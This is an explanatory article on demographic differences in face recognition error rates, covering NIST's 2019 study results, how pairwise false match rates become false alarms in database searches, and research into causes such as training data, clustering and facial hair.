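Across most algorithms, false match rates were lowest for Eastern Europeans and highest for West Africans, East Africans and East Asians. Rates were also raised, but slightly less, for South Asians and Central Americans. The table shows false matches per 100,000 pairs of different people from the same country, of the same sex and both aged 35 to 50, against a target of 3. Yitu, a company in Shanghai, had one of the most accurate algorithms in the study.

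| Country of birth | Imperial College, men | Imperial College, women | Yitu, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| India | 26 | 76 | 4 |
| Nigeria | 47 | 120 | 11 |
| Mexico | 71 | 110 | 37 |
| China | 100 | 280 | 3 |
| Vietnam | 150 | 540 | 11 |
| Somalia | 680 | 4,900 | 250 |

With the Imperial College algorithm, Chinese men had about 30 times as many false matches as Polish men, and Somali men about 200 times as many. A Polish man of about 40 who presented the stolen passport of another Polish man his age would get through about once in 30,000 attempts, compared with about once in 700 for a Vietnamese man with another Vietnamese man's passport. Grother and colleagues compared a hundredfold increase to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

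Somali faces had the highest false match rate with almost every algorithm. The researchers considered mislabelled photos and a small sample as explanations but rejected both. They had 1.7 million comparisons of Somali men, the effect also appeared when they compared Somalis with Ethiopians, and the average similarity scores were high too. Most of the Somali women wore headdresses that left only the face visible, which may have added to their false matches. The men almost never wore anything on their heads, so headwear cannot explain their rate.

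Most algorithms also had more false matches for women than for men, usually 2 to 5 times as many. The two effects multiply. With one cluster of algorithms, West African women had about 300 false matches per 100,000 pairs, 100 times the target rate.

False match rates fell sharply when the two people came from different regions. East Africans, for example, were rarely matched with Eastern Europeans. The regions on NIST's list are not separate populations, though, and rates between West Africa and the Caribbean were higher than usual for two different regions.

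For the mugshots, NIST used race labels and set each algorithm's threshold so that white men had 1 false match per 10,000 pairs. Black and Asian women typically had about ten times that rate. At the same threshold, the Imperial College algorithm had 68 false matches per 10,000 pairs for American Indian women and 47 for men. NIST could not explain these figures but thought mislabelling unlikely, because fingerprints back up the identities in the mugshot database.

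NIST said in its news release, less precisely than in the full study, that false positives for "Asian and African American faces" were often 10 to 100 times as high as for white faces. In the full study, the factor of 100 comes from comparing countries of birth, and the African faces in that comparison belonged to people born in Africa. The figures for African Americans come from the mugshots and show smaller increases. Quoting "100 times" for Black Americans therefore probably overstates what NIST found.

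False match rates also varied with age. Among the application photos, which included nobody under 12, rates were usually highest for people over 65 and were also raised for those aged 12 to 20. The visa photos included younger children. The Imperial College algorithm falsely matched about 2.5% of pairs of children aged four or under who were of the same sex and from the same region, compared with about 0.1% for people in their late twenties and 1% for those over 72.

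### Chinese algorithms and East Asian faces

Some algorithms developed in China did not have the usual high false match rate for East Asians. Yitu's had the same rate for Chinese men as for Polish men. Algorithms from Megvii, Hikvision, Dahua and several other Chinese developers also had much lower rates for East Asians than was typical. A high rate for East Asian faces is therefore not inevitable.

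The evidence is mixed on whether algorithms do best on faces from the country where their developers work. Chinese algorithms from SenseTime and DeepGlint had the usual high false positive rates across East Asia, and the few algorithms that NIST believed came from India and Bangladesh did no better than others on South Asian faces. The news release was again too broad when it said the improvement applied to "algorithms developed in Asia".

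Yitu's algorithm also had a fairly low false match rate for West Africans, which local training photos would not obviously explain. The company said at a 2017 meeting in London that its training data included around a billion photos of Chinese nationals, but NIST did not know whether it had used others. Patrick Grother, the study's lead author, called the Asian results "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data might help, but stressed that the study had not tested causes. Even Yitu's algorithm had about 12 times as many false matches for Mexican men as for Polish men, and about 80 times as many for Somali men.

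### Missed matches

The rate of missed matches depended much more on the algorithm than on the person in the photo. When NIST compared application photos with border photos, the best algorithms missed about 0.1% of pairs showing the same person, and some of the worst missed more than 10%. For the more accurate algorithms, the highest rate for any country was two or three times the lowest. The most accurate algorithm on these photos, from VisionLabs, missed less than 1% in every group except Liberian and Somali women under 45, for whom it missed less than 1.4%.

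Better photos reduced missed matches and the gaps between groups. When both photos were application portraits, missed matches were so rare that NIST had difficulty measuring any difference between groups. Women often had slightly higher miss rates than men, but there were many exceptions. In the border photos, for example, men from Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica had higher rates than women from the same countries. Grother and colleagues concluded that missed matches followed no general pattern by sex or age.

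NIST also pointed out that the rate of missed matches was far below the 35% error rate that had made gender classifiers notorious. That comparison is fair, but it gives no reassurance about false matches, where the gaps between demographic groups were much wider.

The ranking of groups by miss rate depended on the type of photo. In US mugshots, Black people had the lowest miss rates, lower than white people's, while Asians and American Indians had the highest. In border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest miss rates, especially older people.

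Grother and colleagues attributed the difference to image quality. In the border photos, they saw that bright background lights had often left dark-skinned travellers underexposed. Police take mugshots under guidelines that NIST wrote for the FBI in the late 1990s to suit both dark and light skin. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure brightness or contrast. The two collections also contain different people, Americans labelled by race in the mugshots and travellers labelled by country of birth in the border photos. The researchers noted that Black people's low miss rate in the mugshots might have nothing to do with race, since their faces would have aged less if less time had passed between their two photos.

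The claim that face recognition "fails to recognise Black people" is therefore wrong for the mugshots. It is right for African and Caribbean travellers as a group in the border photos, though good algorithms rarely failed and a second attempt would often succeed.

### What the study left out, and what critics made of it

Grother and colleagues did not try to explain the gaps. They did not build a statistical model to separate the effects of race, age, lighting and other factors, and they did not measure skin tone. They could have used software to estimate it from the photos, but they worried that the software might also be less accurate for some groups. They also had no information on how people had interacted with the cameras, so they could not report how often a camera failed to capture a usable photo.

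NIST used no photos from the internet or from surveillance video. Its results therefore come from photos of people who mostly faced the camera, while police and shops often have only a blurred image taken from above.

In October 2019, two months before the study appeared, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argued that NIST's tests on standard portraits "don't translate to everyday scenarios". Grother and colleagues replied that false matches were more common for some groups even in good photos, that their border photos were well below portrait standard, and that some agencies had worked hard to ensure that the photos they used in practice were good. This reply works for passports and mugshots, but it doesn't show how the algorithms perform on stills from shop cameras, which are closer to what West had in mind.

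The industry objected to how people had interpreted the results. In February 2020, a response from the Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, cited an ITIF report from the month before, which described the best algorithms in its title as "neither racist nor sexist". The study largely supports this claim if it means that the algorithms rarely fail to recognise anybody. The claim is much harder to defend for false matches between two photos, because the Imperial College algorithm, one of the more accurate ones, still had 30 times as many for Chinese men as for Polish men.

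Grother and colleagues expected more accurate algorithms to have smaller gaps because they make fewer errors overall. But testers choose the threshold to produce a set false match rate, so a better algorithm mainly reduces missed matches, and the ratio of false matches between two groups can stay as large as before. ITIF's claim has more support in one-to-many searches, where a few developers supplied highly accurate algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives.

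## From pairwise errors to false alarms in a database search

A false match rate applies to one comparison, and a database search usually makes one comparison for every person in the gallery. NIST gave this answer to people who reacted to the 2019 study with "so what?", as it recalls in its slides on demographics. To them, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 looked too small to worry about, even if another group's rate was smaller still.

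### How small rates add up

When a system compares a probe with one stranger, the chance that it does not declare a match is 1 − FMR. If the gallery holds N strangers and the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of them matches is 1 − FMR multiplied by itself N times. In all other cases the search returns at least one wrong person, so:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is far below 1, a simpler formula gives almost the same answer:

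FPIR ≈ N × FMR

The simpler formula gives the average number of false matches per search. The exact formula gives the share of searches with at least one false match, which is lower because some searches produce more than one. With a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the two compare as follows.

| People in the gallery | N × FMR | Exact FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
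| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1,000% | over 99.9% |

So with 10,000 people in the gallery, nearly two in three searches for somebody who isn't there would return a stranger.

Even a much lower rate produces regular false alarms if enough people walk past the camera. NIST gives the example of a casino with a watchlist of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching somebody on the list. With 10,000 visitors a day, staff can expect about five false alarms and would have to check each one, perhaps by taking more photos or looking at the visitor's car and companions. If the false match rate were ten times higher, they would have about fifty a day.

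Systems that search large galleries usually use a higher threshold. To search a gallery of a million people with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%, a system needs a false match rate of about 1 in 100 million, far below the usual targets for one-to-one systems. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer for everyone, but one group's FPIR can still be ten times another's.

A higher threshold also causes more misses. In searches of mugshot galleries of at least a million people, Grother and colleagues found that a one-to-many algorithm from Imperial College London missed about half the people it should have found when they lowered its FPIR to 1 in 10,000. They thought twins and siblings were part of the reason, since a gallery that size can include people who look so much like the person being searched for that only a very high threshold excludes them.

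### A gallery with more than one group

The basic formula assumes a single false match rate, but the rate depends on who is in both photos. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from June 2022, extends it to a mixed gallery. For a person from group i, each group in the gallery adds its own chance of a false match:

FPIRᵢ ≈ (FMRᵢ₁ × n₁) + (FMRᵢ₂ × n₂) + …

Here n₁ is the number of people from group 1 in the gallery, and FMRᵢ₁ is the rate at which the algorithm falsely matches people from group i with people from group 1. The exact version again multiplies the chances of *no* match:

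FPIRᵢ = 1 − (1 − FMRᵢ₁)^n₁ × (1 − FMRᵢ₂)^n₂ × …

NIST uses a hypothetical gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm in this example falsely matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and it never matches a woman with a man.

Women: (1/100,000 × 20,000) + (0 × 80,000) = 0.2

Men: (0 × 20,000) + (1/10,000,000 × 80,000) = 0.008

The exact formula gives a rate of 0.18 for women, so the approximation is still tolerable. If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 200 of the women and 8 of the men will produce a false alarm. Women are a fifth of the gallery, but searches for women produce 96% of the false alarms. The gallery has four times as many men as women, but this is far too few to offset men's false match rate being a hundred times lower.

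The zeros in the example are a simplification. In NIST's search tests, the rate at which people matched somebody from a different group was generally at least ten times lower than the rate within their own group. But those groups came from regions far apart, and according to the 2022 note, false matches between groups, such as those between males and females aged 12 to 20, are too common to ignore.

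Suppliers often recommend a threshold based on their own trials, with an expected FPIR for each gallery size. If the trials included few people from a group with a high false match rate, the customer will get more false alarms than the supplier predicted once it enrols and searches for members of that group.

### Who is in the database, and who gets searched for

Arrest databases rarely have the same demographic makeup as the population. Suppose a city has a million residents, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority. The police have a gallery of 100,000 arrest photos and run 10,000 searches, all for people who are not in the gallery. The algorithm never matches a member of one group to a member of the other, and it falsely matches two members of the majority once in 10 million comparisons. The other conditions vary across the table. "Even" means that half the photos, or half the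 searches, are of the minority, and "proportional" means that a fifth are.

| Minority's false match rate | Gallery | Searches | False alarms, majority | False alarms, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as majority's | Proportional | Proportional | 64 | 4 |
| Same as majority's | Even | Even | 25 | 25 |
| Ten times majority's | Proportional | Proportional | 64 | 40 |
| Ten times majority's | Even | Proportional | 40 | 100 |
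| Ten times majority's | Even | Even | 25 | 250 |

With an even-handed algorithm and a proportional gallery, the minority has only 6% of the false alarms, because each of its members has fewer people of the same group to match against. Over-representation alone, in the second row, raises its share to half. In the last row, the algorithm's tenfold gap raises the minority's false alarms from 4 to 40, and over-representation multiplies that by 2.5 for the gallery and by 2.5 again for the searches, to reach 250. The minority, a fifth of the residents, then has 91% of the false alarms.

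The last two rows also show that adding minority photos to the gallery raises the FPIR, the risk of a false alarm in each search for a member of the minority. Running more such searches produces more false alarms without changing the FPIR.

The gallery's makeup matters this much only because false matches between faces occur mostly within demographic groups. NIST notes that, for fingerprints and irises, researchers widely believe two strangers are equally unlikely to match whatever groups they belong to. If so, every search of a given gallery would carry the same risk of a false match, whoever was in the probe image, although an over-represented group would still account for more of the people wrongly returned.

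NIST's search test shows that an unbalanced gallery can make an algorithm's gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is. The gallery covers about 350,000 people, including 94,115 women born in East Asia, 27,994 born in Eastern Europe and 10,675 born in West Africa. In one result that NIST singles out, East Asian women had about 200 times the FPIR of East European women. But they also had 3.4 times as many women of their own group to match against, so the gap in the underlying false match rate was about 60 times. (The exact formula gives about 75, because the East Asian women's FPIR was around 40%, too high for the approximation to work well.) In another result, West African women had about 19 times the FPIR of East European women, but the gallery held less than half as many of them, so the underlying gap was about 50 times. Most of the roughly tenfold difference between the East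 Asian and West African FPIRs therefore came from the gallery.

NIST's *Identification error characteristics by race and sex* (2019) had avoided this problem by using three balanced galleries, all made from mugshots of people aged roughly 20 to 40. One held 800,000 each of Black men and white men, another 800,000 each of white women and white men, and the third 500,000 each of Black women and Black men. NIST searched each gallery for 200,000 people who were not in it, 100,000 from each of its two groups. With many algorithms, Black women had about ten times the FPIR of Black men at the same threshold. The gallery's make-up cannot explain this difference, since it held equal numbers of both sexes.

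### Searches that do not follow the formula

The formula applies to a system that compares the probe separately with each person in the gallery and then sorts the scores. Most search algorithms work this way, but a significant minority do not, and for those the formula can be badly wrong.

Some developers *normalise* the scores, adjusting each one according to the other scores in the same search. In NIST's example, which uses a gallery of 13 people, this widens the top candidate's lead. The highest score rises from 9.810 to 10.000, the next two fall from 6.626 to 5.026 and from 6.023 to 4.823, and the rest stay the same.

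A simple version of this idea shows how it could narrow a demographic gap. Suppose two people from different groups are both missing from the gallery. In the first person's search, the best-scoring stranger gets 0.50 and the runners-up get about 0.45. In the second person's search, the algorithm scores strangers as more similar, giving the best 0.70 and the runners-up about 0.65. A fixed threshold of 0.60 produces a false alarm only for the second person, but the best candidate's lead over the runners-up is about 0.05 in both searches. If both people were in the gallery and their correct matches scored 0.90, the leads would be about 0.45 and 0.25. Requiring a lead of at least 0.20 would accept both correct matches and reject both strangers.

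The same adjustment could stop false alarms from increasing with the size of the gallery. A larger gallery contains closer lookalikes, but it tends to raise the scores of the best candidate and the runners-up together, so the gap between them changes little. One-to-one verification can't use this method because it produces only one score. The adjustment also makes scores harder to interpret, because the same pair of photos can score differently in two databases.

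Other developers use an index to make searches faster. Before any search, the software arranges the templates in a structure such as a graph that links similar faces. During a search, it follows the links towards the faces most like the probe and skips most of the gallery. This breaks the assumption that a search makes N comparisons, but it doesn't necessarily reduce false positives. Grother and colleagues point out that the software still looks for the most similar faces, which are the ones likely to cause a false match. NIST advises testing search algorithms separately rather than predicting their behaviour from one-to-one results.

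### The six developers with stable false positive rates

In the 2019 study, Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks supplied search algorithms that had no detectable gap in false positives between demographic groups or had stable false positive rates. Their rates also stayed roughly the same as the gallery grew, contrary to the formula. One of NEC's algorithms was by many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested, so stable rates did not require giving up accuracy.

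Unlike other algorithms, an Idemia algorithm that NIST tested on the balanced galleries at a single threshold had closely similar FPIRs for Black and white men, for Black men and women, and for white men and women. The Security Industry Association added that the six included current suppliers to the FBI and to the US border agency's system for checking travellers' faces. That is relevant to judging those agencies if they use the versions that NIST tested.

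The "undetectable" result is also limited to the balanced galleries, which contained only young adults, Black or white, in good-quality American mugshots. NIST had not run these search algorithms on faces from the 24 countries where it found the largest gaps in one-to-one matching, so the result doesn't show that the six algorithms would have treated, for example, Somali and Polish faces alike.

Grother and colleagues wrote that Idemia had explained its method in public, citing a talk that Stéphane Gentric of Idemia gave at a NIST conference in November 2018. They cited the same talk when they suggested that developers who lack diverse training photos could change the *cost function*, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The NIST study does not describe Idemia's cost function, but a developer could, for example, add a penalty whenever pairs of strangers in one group get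 higher similarity scores on average than pairs of strangers in another. This would push the network to separate faces in the first group more sharply.

A different cost function is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a system that makes N separate comparisons at a fixed threshold should produce more false alarms as N grows, however good its templates, and Idemia's did not. According to the 2022 note, some algorithms specifically stabilise the highest scores that strangers receive, so that false alarms no longer depend on the size of the gallery, and this also reduces the differences between groups. Idemia probably combined a change in training with some adjustment of this kind during the search. In a presentation five years later, Idemia's Gentric (2023) still listed fairness among the main open research topics in face recognition, although he no longer included accuracy for cooperative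 people in controlled conditions.

### Searches without a threshold

In investigation mode, every search returns a fixed number of faces, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% for every group, whichever algorithm the police use. If that number is 50, a high false match rate for Black women does not make the list any longer.

The groups can still end up with very different numbers of wrong candidates, because police search for some groups more than others. In the city described earlier, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery would return 500,000 wrong candidates. If half the searches are for members of the minority, and lookalikes mostly come from the same group as the probe, about half of those candidates will come from the minority, which is a fifth of the population. All the candidates will be people with an arrest photo, since the gallery contains nobody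 else. If the gallery is split evenly between the two groups, it includes one in four minority residents and one in sixteen majority residents.

The size and make-up of the gallery also affect how convincing the wrong candidates look. In 331,254 searches for people who were not in the gallery, NIST found that galleries of 12 million people tended to produce higher scores than galleries of 1.6 million, because they contained more people who resembled the person being searched for. For the same reason, if a gallery contains far more young Black men than young white men, the top candidates will probably resemble a young Black suspect more closely than a young white one, even if the algorithm treats both groups alike.

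An algorithm's own gap between groups can also affect the order of the list when the right person is in the gallery. Grother and colleagues found that searches for white women were more likely than searches for white men to put the correct person in the top ranks, but that this was less true of Black women. They suggested that other Black women may have ranked above the correct one. In searches of one mugshot against others, reviewers very often look only at the first candidate, so a wrong face at the top can matter even when the right one is just below it.

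The outcome then depends on the reviewer. Grother and colleagues cite research showing that people are often poor at matching unfamiliar faces, that ability varies widely, and that performance depends on the race and sex of both the reviewer and the person in the photo. If the screen shows similarity scores, reviewers will see higher scores for wrong candidates in some groups, notably Black women, and may come to trust those matches more. The evidence that scores affect reviewers in this way is weak. An earlier study of fingerprint examiners found little sign that scores influenced them. The order of the candidates did influence them, and they were more likely to miss a correct match far down the list. The study did not test whether this effect differed between demographic groups.

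Reviewers would make fewer of these mistakes if they knew when the suspect was probably not in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a way to estimate this from the top candidate's other photos. If the probe shows that person, their other photos should also rank near the top, whereas a chance lookalike's other photos are more likely to be scattered down the list. The researchers trained a classifier on those ranks and tested it with two datasets and four face matchers. It worked on mugshot-quality probes and on blurred or low-resolution ones, with similar accuracy across demographic groups. But it can't help when the police have only one photo of the top candidate.

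## Why strangers in some groups are mistaken for each other more often

In 2019, Grother and colleagues wrote that they did not know why false match rates were so much higher for African faces than for East European ones. A common guess was that developers had trained their networks on too few African faces. The guess is at least partly right, because retraining an algorithm on different people changes which groups it performs poorly on. But training on equal numbers of photos from each group has not made error rates equal.

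### How templates get crowded together

One can picture a template as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where faces the network treats as similar lie close together. To place photos of the same person close together and photos of different people far apart, the network has to pick out features that stay the same across one person's photos but differ between people. Klare, Burge and colleagues pointed out in *Face Recognition Performance* (2012) that which features it picks depends on whose faces the developer trains it on. The features that best distinguish Black people may differ from those that best distinguish white people, so a system trained mostly on white faces may discard information it needs for Black faces.

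The network also gets little training in telling members of a small group apart. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the people in a training set, and the developer pairs strangers at random. Both strangers will come from that group in only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the pairs, compared with 64% for a group that makes up 80% of the set. When a pair includes someone from the small group, the other person nearly always comes from a different group. Features that differ between the groups, such as the width of the nose, are then usually enough to tell the two people apart. Training therefore does little to teach the network what distinguishes one member of the small group from another, and their templates can end up close together. Developers have more elaborate methods than random pairing, but they still have few examples from the small group.

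Crowding raises the similarity scores between strangers in the same group. In an invented example, these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each of two groups. The average is 0.20 in the first group and 0.30 in the second, and the match threshold is 0.60 for both.

| Score | Stranger pairs at or above it, first group | Stranger pairs at or above it, second group | Ratio |
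|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 16% | 50% | 3 |
| 0.40 | 2.3% | 16% | 7 |
| 0.50 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 |
| 0.60 (threshold) | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 |

The two curves overlap a great deal, but the second group has 43 times as many false matches because the threshold lies far out in the tail of both. A stricter threshold would make false matches rarer in both groups but increase the ratio between them. If genuine scores had the same distribution in both groups, the rates of missed matches would be equal despite the large gap in false matches.

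NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with results from March 2025, gives much the same account. It attributes differences in false matches to shifted score distributions, and says that under-representation in the training photos can cause them. It also says that false matches occur mainly because two faces are anatomically similar. The two statements are compatible, since how similar an algorithm rates two faces depends on which features it has learned to measure.

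### Evidence that training data matters

People recognise faces of their own race more accurately than others, which psychologists call the *other-race effect*. It appears in infants between three and nine months old, probably because they get more practice with the kinds of faces around them. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) looked for the same effect in software. They took 13 algorithms from a 2006 NIST test and combined the scores of the eight from France, Germany and the United States into one "Western" algorithm, and those of the five from China, Japan and Korea into an "East Asian" one.

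They ran both algorithms on about 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces and 3.4 million pairs of white faces, all of people aged 18 to 35. At the low false match rates that security systems need, the Western algorithm was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian algorithm on East Asian faces. Some of the strangers in these pairs differed in sex or age, so the researchers also ran a smaller test on 80 pairs matched for both. In that test, both algorithms were more accurate on white faces than on East Asian faces, but the gap was much larger for the Western algorithm.

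Training data is a plausible cause, but Phillips and colleagues never saw the data the developers had used. They knew that all the developers had taken part in an earlier competition, in which 70% of the photos showed white people and 22% showed East Asians, and suspected that the East Asian developers had added more local faces. Grother and colleagues noted that the Phillips study was also limited because it did not separate false matches from missed matches.

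Klare and colleagues trained several versions of their own algorithm, each on a different mix of people, using mugshots from the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida. The Black-only and white-only versions were each trained on about 8,000 people, with two photos per person. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group so that one in 1,000 pairs of strangers matched, and counted the missed matches. A group whose pairs of strangers get high similarity scores needs a higher threshold and so loses more genuine matches, which means this measure reflects crowding but cannot isolate it.

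| Training | Missed matches, Black people | Missed matches, white people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people only | 24.6% | 15.5% | 9.1 points |
| Equal numbers from each group | 21.6% | 17.0% | 4.6 points |
| Black people only | 19.8% | 19.0% | 0.8 points |
| None (a fixed method) | 34.7% | 29.5% | 5.2 points |

Only the training photos differed between the first three rows, so the results are direct evidence that the photos' demographic mix affects the gap. They are also evidence that equal numbers from each group are not enough to close it, since balanced training left a gap about as large as the untrained method's. That method compares each pixel's brightness with its neighbours' and counts the resulting patterns.

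Klare and colleagues went too far in taking the untrained method's results as a sign that some groups are inherently harder to recognise. The method had no training set to skew its results, but people still chose its features and lit the photos, and either could have made some groups harder to recognise. The experiment also predates the deep neural networks in current products, which learn many more of their own features, so the size of the effect may be different today.

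NIST's finding that several Chinese algorithms had low false match rates for East Asians also suggests that training data matters, and the results for individual countries strengthen that evidence. With the Imperial College algorithm, men from all six East Asian countries in the study had between about 70 and 150 false matches per 100,000 pairs. With Yitu's algorithm, which was trained on a very large number of photos of Chinese people, the rate was 3 for Chinese men, but 8 for Thai, 10 for Korean, 11 for Vietnamese, 14 for Japanese and 30 for Filipino men. With an algorithm from another Chinese company, Star Hybrid, the improvement appeared only in comparisons involving Chinese faces.

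This still compares companies, which differ in much more than their photos. Grother and colleagues acknowledged that "some other factor intrinsic to the development" might be responsible.

### Equal numbers, unequal errors

Training sets often contain more men than women, and most algorithms falsely match women more often than men. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues tested whether the imbalance caused the difference in false matches. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), they cut two large photo collections down to equal numbers of men and women with equal numbers of images, and trained a network from scratch on each collection. They then tested the networks on four sets of faces, including separate African-American, white and Asian sets.

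Accuracy was still lower for women. Pairs of different women tended to score higher than pairs of different men, while two photos of the same woman tended to score lower than two of the same man. Balanced training data did narrow the gap in how well the networks separated genuine from impostor pairs, according to *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020). The older experiment by Klare and colleagues had a similar result. Their algorithm missed 27.0% of genuine pairs of women after balanced training and 28.5% after training on women alone, compared with 13.8% and 15.0% for men.

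For race, many researchers use a training set called BUPT-Balancedface. According to *Meta Balanced Network for Fair Face Recognition* (2022), it contains 1.3 million photos of 28,000 celebrities, and its makers designed it to represent different skin tones about equally. It has 7,000 people in each of four groups, labelled Caucasian, African, Asian and Indian. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) used the set to train all its models.

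The groups have equal numbers of people but differ in other ways. *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2* (2023) notes that the Indian group has notably fewer photos per person, about 39 compared with about 46 in other groups. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) measured how much of each photo the face fills, and found that Asian and Indian faces had a different range of sizes from African and white ones. In its test set, Racial Faces in the Wild, all four groups had sizes like those of the African and white training faces. A network trained on the "balanced" set is therefore trained on Asian and Indian faces in one range of sizes and tested on them in another.

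Brightness and head position also vary in BUPT-Balancedface. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023) found that the average brightness of photos in this dataset and two similar ones ranged from below 10 to above 220, so some are nearly black and others washed out. Such variety is useful in training but can mislead in a test set, because if one group's photos are worse, the algorithm will seem worse at recognising that group.

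When training on equal numbers of people from each group fails to equalize errors, the photos may still have differed between groups, or equal numbers may have been the wrong target. In Klare and colleagues' experiment, error rates for Black and white people were closest when the training set included no white people.

### Clustering by sex and race

In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020), Howard, Sirotin and colleagues studied how far commercial face recognition algorithms rely on features that people of the same sex and race share. They ran photos of 333 volunteers through five of these algorithms and, for comparison, images of the volunteers' left eyes through an iris recognition algorithm. All five face algorithms, but not the iris algorithm, gave higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers of the same sex and race than to pairs who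 differed in both.

The companies did not reveal how their algorithms worked, so the researchers could study only the scores. For each algorithm, they made a grid of the average score for every pair of volunteers. They analyzed the grid with principal component analysis, a statistical method that separates it into patterns and ranks them by how much of the variation each explains. If an algorithm compared faces only by nose width, for example, the top pattern would order the volunteers from narrowest nose to broadest. The researchers counted a pattern as clustered if people of the same sex and race were closer together along it than they would be if the group labels were shuffled at random.

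On average, 14 of the 333 patterns in the face scores were clustered, when chance alone would produce about three. Only one of the iris patterns was clustered. Clustering accounted for 10% of the variation in face scores (6% to 14%, depending on the algorithm) and less than 2% in iris scores. A 10% share can still matter because false matches come from the extreme end of the curve, where a small shift in scores has a large effect. Removing the clustered patterns made strangers of the same sex and race stand out less, but it also made the algorithms somewhat worse at separating genuine pairs from impostors.

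Biometric Update's *American researchers probe where biometric bias comes in* reports that a later paper from the same laboratory attributed biometric bias in general to "demographic clustering". Clustering explains well why false matches fall mostly within groups, and why an unbalanced gallery harms the group that fills it. It explains less well why groups differ in one-to-one tests. Polish men also resemble each other more than they resemble Somali men, yet they have far fewer false matches than Somali men do. Something must make the clustering tighter in some groups than in others, and uneven training data could do that.

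Iris recognition is different because much of the iris's texture forms by chance as the eye develops. Even one person's two irises have different textures, and published iris algorithms can tell identical twins apart. Iris cameras also capture the skin around the eye, from which both people and software can judge sex and race, but the usual iris algorithms don't use that skin. Grother and colleagues cautioned that genes have some influence on iris texture, so a very large database might reveal an effect that data from 333 volunteers could not.

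### Skin tone, face shape and hair

False match rates do not follow skin tone. With the Imperial College algorithm, Chinese men had about twice as many false matches as Nigerian men and about four times as many as Indian men. Women also had higher rates than men from the same country. NIST did not measure anyone's skin tone, so these comparisons rely on national averages, but they are enough to rule out dark skin as the general explanation.

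It is harder to rule out the possibility that face shapes vary less in some populations. Phillips and colleagues cited two reviews of experiments on human observers that found no sign of any race being inherently harder to tell apart. Yitu's algorithm distinguished Chinese men as well as Polish ones, but it had a very high false match rate for Somali men. Either Somali faces vary less in the features that current algorithms measure, or none of the developers had many Somali faces to train on. NIST's test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

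Facial hair probably contributes to the gap between women and men. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2023), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, found that differences in facial hair make different men look less alike on average. One man may have a beard while another is clean-shaven, a difference that rarely exists between two women. In earlier work, Albiero and colleagues found that the gap remained after they removed photos in which hair or a hat covered part of the forehead, but that step would not have removed the effect of beards.

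### Relatives and wrong labels

Some false matches may be between close relatives, and others may be correct matches between mislabelled photos. In NIST's tests, identical twins cause false matches at every practical threshold, and Grother and colleagues expected fraternal twins and siblings to have similar faces too. If a database lists one man under two names, a correct match between his photos is counted as false. When the error rate is low, a few such cases can raise it substantially. NIST made 1.7 million comparisons of Somali men, which would produce about 52 false matches at the target rate of 3 per 100,000. Another 52 pairs of mislabelled photos would have doubled the rate.

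The gaps are much too large for brothers or duplicate records to be the main cause. At the rate NIST measured, the Imperial College algorithm produced nearly 12,000 false matches among the Somali men. NIST had 2,632 photos of them and compared roughly half with the other half, so each photo matched, on average, about nine photos of supposedly different men. Few men could have had that many brothers or duplicate records in the sample.

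Comparing algorithms also suggests that mislabelled photos and identical twins did not cause most of the Imperial College algorithm's false matches between Chinese men. That algorithm made 100 false matches per 100,000 pairs, while Yitu's made 3. If mislabelled photos or twins had been the main cause, Yitu's algorithm should have made nearly as many false matches, because an accurate algorithm should match two photos of the same man even if they are labelled with different names, and identical twins fool all the face algorithms.

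### Recent work on causes

Papers from 2025 and 2026 favour different explanations. *Frequency Matters* (2025) lists earlier suggestions, including the size and brightness of the face in the photo, then examines whether networks rely on different patterns of light and dark, coarse or fine, for different ethnic groups. If they do, the cause would lie in what the networks have learned, which is consistent with uneven training data but does not prove that it is responsible. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points to studies of hairstyle and of how regions of the face differ between groups.

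These explanations are hard to separate using photos of real people. According to *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), it is practically impossible to collect photos in which age, lighting and pose are distributed equally across groups. With computer-generated faces, a researcher can in principle change one attribute and keep the rest the same.

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (November 2026) used 4,991 such synthetic people. In simulated video, one recognition system's false match rate for Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces was 2 to 2.5 times its average. The result does not identify the cause of this gap. Image generators learn from photographs too, and one trained on few Indonesian faces might make them too much alike. Part of the measured gap would then come from the generator rather than the recognition system.

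## How cameras, lighting and appearance change the error rates

Training data and facial similarity mainly affect false matches, while missed matches depend more on the quality of the photographs. A camera that regularly takes worse pictures of one group will therefore cause more missed matches in that group.

### Too dark, too bright, or from the wrong angle

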